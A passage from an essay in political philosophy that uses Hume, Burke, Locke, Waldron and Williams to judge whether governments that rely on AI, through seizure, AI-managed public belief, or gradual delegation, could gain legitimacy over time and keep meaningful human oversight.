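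It would be more informative to count the occasions on which people could have removed or changed their government without intolerable hardship, knew that they could, and chose not to. A republic with elections every four years has 25 such occasions in a century, while a government with automated police and no elections has none, however long it lasts. Neither Hume nor Burke counted this way, but doing so would give a concrete meaning to Burke's phrase "election of ages and of generations". His phrase overstated how much choice people had under the constitution he was describing, since most of them could not vote.

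### Three governments after 120 years

Recent writing on AI and political power is mostly about how to prevent lasting autocracies, rather than whether one could become legitimate. Three imaginary cases help show what Hume and Burke would have to accept and what they could refuse.

In the first case, a small group takes over a country and rules it with the help of AI. After 120 years most people still hate the government, but its automated police make resistance hopeless. The second case is the same, except that AI has managed what people read, what they learn at school and what answers they get to their questions. Nearly everyone now sincerely believes the government is rightful.

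In the third case, elected parliaments gradually hand most of the administration to AI over 120 years, and nobody seizes power. Courts can still overrule the AI, opposition parties can win elections, and voters can remove both the ministers and the AI.

The verdicts below are inferences from principles that the five thinkers set out for other cases.

| | Seized and still hated | Seized, and accepted because AI manages what people learn | Adopted gradually, with real checks |
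|---|---|---|---|
| **Hume** | No title from long possession, because people's scruples never faded. They may still have good reason to obey. | Probably a title, unless the government is tyrannical. | The old constitution's title continues. |
| **Burke** | No title. Fear explains the silence. | Possibly a title by prescription, but no presumption that the government is good. | A title by prescription. The new parts have yet to earn a presumption of their own. |
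| **Locke** | No right to rule. The people have never been free to consent. | No right to rule, for the same reason. | Rightful while people freely consent through their representatives. |
| **Waldron** | No right to rule. The injustice is still going on. | Probably no right to rule, though people's dependence on the system may require a slow handover. | There is no injustice to supersede. |
| **Williams** | Not legitimate. It cannot justify its power to the people it coerces. | The acceptance does not count, so the government needs another justification. | Legitimate if it has a justification acceptable to each subject. |

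Burke's verdict on the hated government is less certain than the others. He wrote that the latest prescription replaces all earlier ones, and he never said that subjects must like their rulers. But he thought the conquest of Ireland remained unacceptable over time because its laws kept most people out of the benefits of society. He also described Jacobin France as a country where people were too frightened to speak. A government that ruled by fear for 120 years would fail because it frightened people into silence, and very likely also because it kept most of them out of the benefits of society.

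### Obeying a government that one hates

Hume's argument from the need for order applies even to a government that has no title from time. The hated government in the first case may not be especially cruel. Suppose it keeps the streets safe, its courts settle ordinary disputes fairly, and its AI systems run the water supply, the hospitals and the banks. Its opponents agree that it should go but not on what should replace it. A failed uprising would kill thousands and leave the rulers more frightened and more violent, as Hume warned. A successful one might put the same AI systems in the hands of another small group. If the fighting damaged food and water supplies, the shortages could kill far more people than the battles.

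Many tolerable governments have also grown out of conquests no better than this one. If the English had fought every descendant of William the Conqueror, they might have had three centuries of war and no Parliament. Someone who hates the government may still pay his taxes and refuse to join a hopeless rebellion because he has compared the alternatives more carefully than the rebels have, not because he is a coward or has been fooled.

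This is a strong argument for obedience, but the 120 years add little to it. It applied nearly as well in the first year, once the new rulers had firm control and no rival could remove them without a war. It gives people a reason to keep the laws that hold society together, but no reason to believe in the government's right to rule, inform on its critics or help it stay in power if a peaceful alternative appears. AI could make a peaceful change of government easier. People depend on the hospitals rather than the rulers, and if the machines can run the hospitals under one set of rulers, they can probably run them during a change to another.

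Lock-in affects the argument more seriously. Hume thought obedience was always provisional. An Englishman who put up with a bad king could still rebel later if the king became a tyrant, so he risked little by waiting. Under a government that grows harder to remove each year, a citizen who waits may lose his last chance to rebel. Kulveit and colleagues also expect governments to find it easier to withdraw civil liberties as they depend less on their citizens, so a mild regime might not stay mild.

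A Humean would therefore have to weigh peace now against the risk of a tyranny that nobody could end. That risk is a strong reason for early and peaceful opposition, such as strikes while the government still needs workers and lawsuits while judges still decide them. It does not justify a war whenever someone predicts lock-in, because such predictions are uncertain and Hume thought people were already too ready to find exceptions to the duty to obey.

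### Acceptance that AI has managed

The second government is a harder test for Hume. If a ruler gains his title when his subjects stop feeling scruples, then this ruler gains it too, presumably within fifteen years if that is how long it takes to remove their scruples. The tyranny exception might not apply, since the government could be gentle. On Sagar's reading, general acceptance gives a government its authority, so it is hard to see how Hume could object. Hardin's reading avoids this result, but only because Hume then has nothing to say about whether people should be loyal.

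A follower of Hume could add Williams's critical theory principle, which disregards acceptance produced by the power it is supposed to justify. Acceptance would then not count in the clearest version of the case, in which the government bans other sources of information and trains its AI to praise it. The addition would have some basis in Hume's own work, since he noticed that politicians use education to make rebellion seem worse than it is. But it would mean giving up the idea that general opinion settles questions of allegiance.

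Some managed acceptance might involve no lies and very little force. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) studies what happens when people learn from an AI model that has learned from people. Each side treats the other's opinion as new evidence, although that opinion partly repeats its own. The paper proves that if the trust between them is strong enough, the group will fail to reach the truth and can become confident of something false.

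The paper's example has 101 members, which we can take as one AI and 100 people. False beliefs lock in when each side discounts the other's reported opinion by a factor of less than ten. If each person gives the AI's opinion one tenth of its full weight, and the AI does the same with each of theirs, an error returns to the AI at 100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 times its original strength. With any more trust, the error grows each time it goes round. According to the paper, other forces pull people away from lock-in, and nobody yet knows how these interact with the feedback loop.

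Williams's principle might not apply to a belief formed this way, since a coercive power may not have produced it. But the belief would be poor evidence that the government was good, because a hundred people who have consulted the same adviser are closer to one witness than to a hundred. Burke's claim that "the species is wise" when given time assumes that people's judgments are at least partly their own.

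Burke also required a nation to have flourished under its constitution, and he thought that even uneducated people could judge oppression because they felt it. A government that falsifies the figures for bread production still can't convince hungry people that they have eaten, though it might convince them that their hunger is unusual or that people in other countries are hungrier. If the government feeds everyone and persecutes nobody, its subjects have no oppression to feel. Burke's presumption would still fail, because the people who judged the government would know only what it let them know. But he never made a title by prescription depend on well-informed subjects, so he might have to grant the government that title.

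Locke and Williams avoid this result more easily, since both ask how the government came to be accepted. Neither has to say the government could never become rightful. If the rulers opened the archives, allowed rival AI systems and newspapers, and let people vote them out, later acceptance could begin to count. This might take some years, because people who have never read banned news may not go looking for it, as Chen and Yang found in China. The 120 years of managed belief would contribute nothing to this new acceptance.

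### Checks that exist only on paper

All five thinkers could approve the third government, because the use of AI is not in itself an objection. A tax office that runs on software is as lawful as one that runs on clerks if the same parliament controls it. The gradual change would also appeal to Burke, who distrusted constitutions designed all at once.

But the approval depends on whether the courts, the opposition and the voters can still control the administration. Kulveit and colleagues describe how democratic procedures could survive while losing most of their effect. Politicians would still pass the laws, but they would ask AI what to pass, how to word it and what existing law said. An oversight board would meet every month, but it might need other AI systems to understand the ones it oversaw. The state would also have less reason to listen to its citizens as it came to need them less.

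Weak oversight of this sort already exists. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined six AI systems used for surveillance, policing or military purposes in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They call an accountability process a "symbolic safeguard" if nobody meaningfully enforces it. They found that rules requiring human oversight achieved little when a system's users did not follow them, and that responsibility could disappear when several agencies and companies shared a system. These weaknesses appeared in democracies as well as autocracies. Because they compared only six systems, all with enough public documentation to study, their work shows that safeguards can fail in this way but not how often they do.

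Bullock and colleagues recommend institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight. One can test whether oversight is meaningful by asking whether the system has ever changed because a court ruled against it, and whether a party that campaigned against it could switch it off after winning. Parliament may have the legal right to shut down the system that pays pensions, but it cannot use that right if doing so would leave millions of people without money and no official remembers how to pay them by hand. Carrozza and colleagues similarly argue that facial recognition is hard to remove once a government has connected it to national identity records, even if a different government takes over.

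Both doctrines have difficulty objecting to a slow loss of control, because each small step soon has custom in its favour. If a legislature let its power pass to an automated executive over forty years, Hume's principles might imply that it had nothing left to defend, like a parliament that had lost its share of power to a king a couple of reigns earlier. Burke's view that a new prescription replaces the old one suggests the same conclusion.

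Property law offers both doctrines a reason to withhold approval. When Mason quarried stone from a tunnel beneath Carter's field, the years did not count against Carter, because he could not see what Mason was doing. A minister who abolishes elections acts openly, so everyone can object. But if control passes to software that members of parliament cannot inspect, while the familiar ceremonies continue, the loss is hidden, as the tunnel was. Under the ordinary rules of prescription, time should not begin to run until the people losing power can see that they are losing it.
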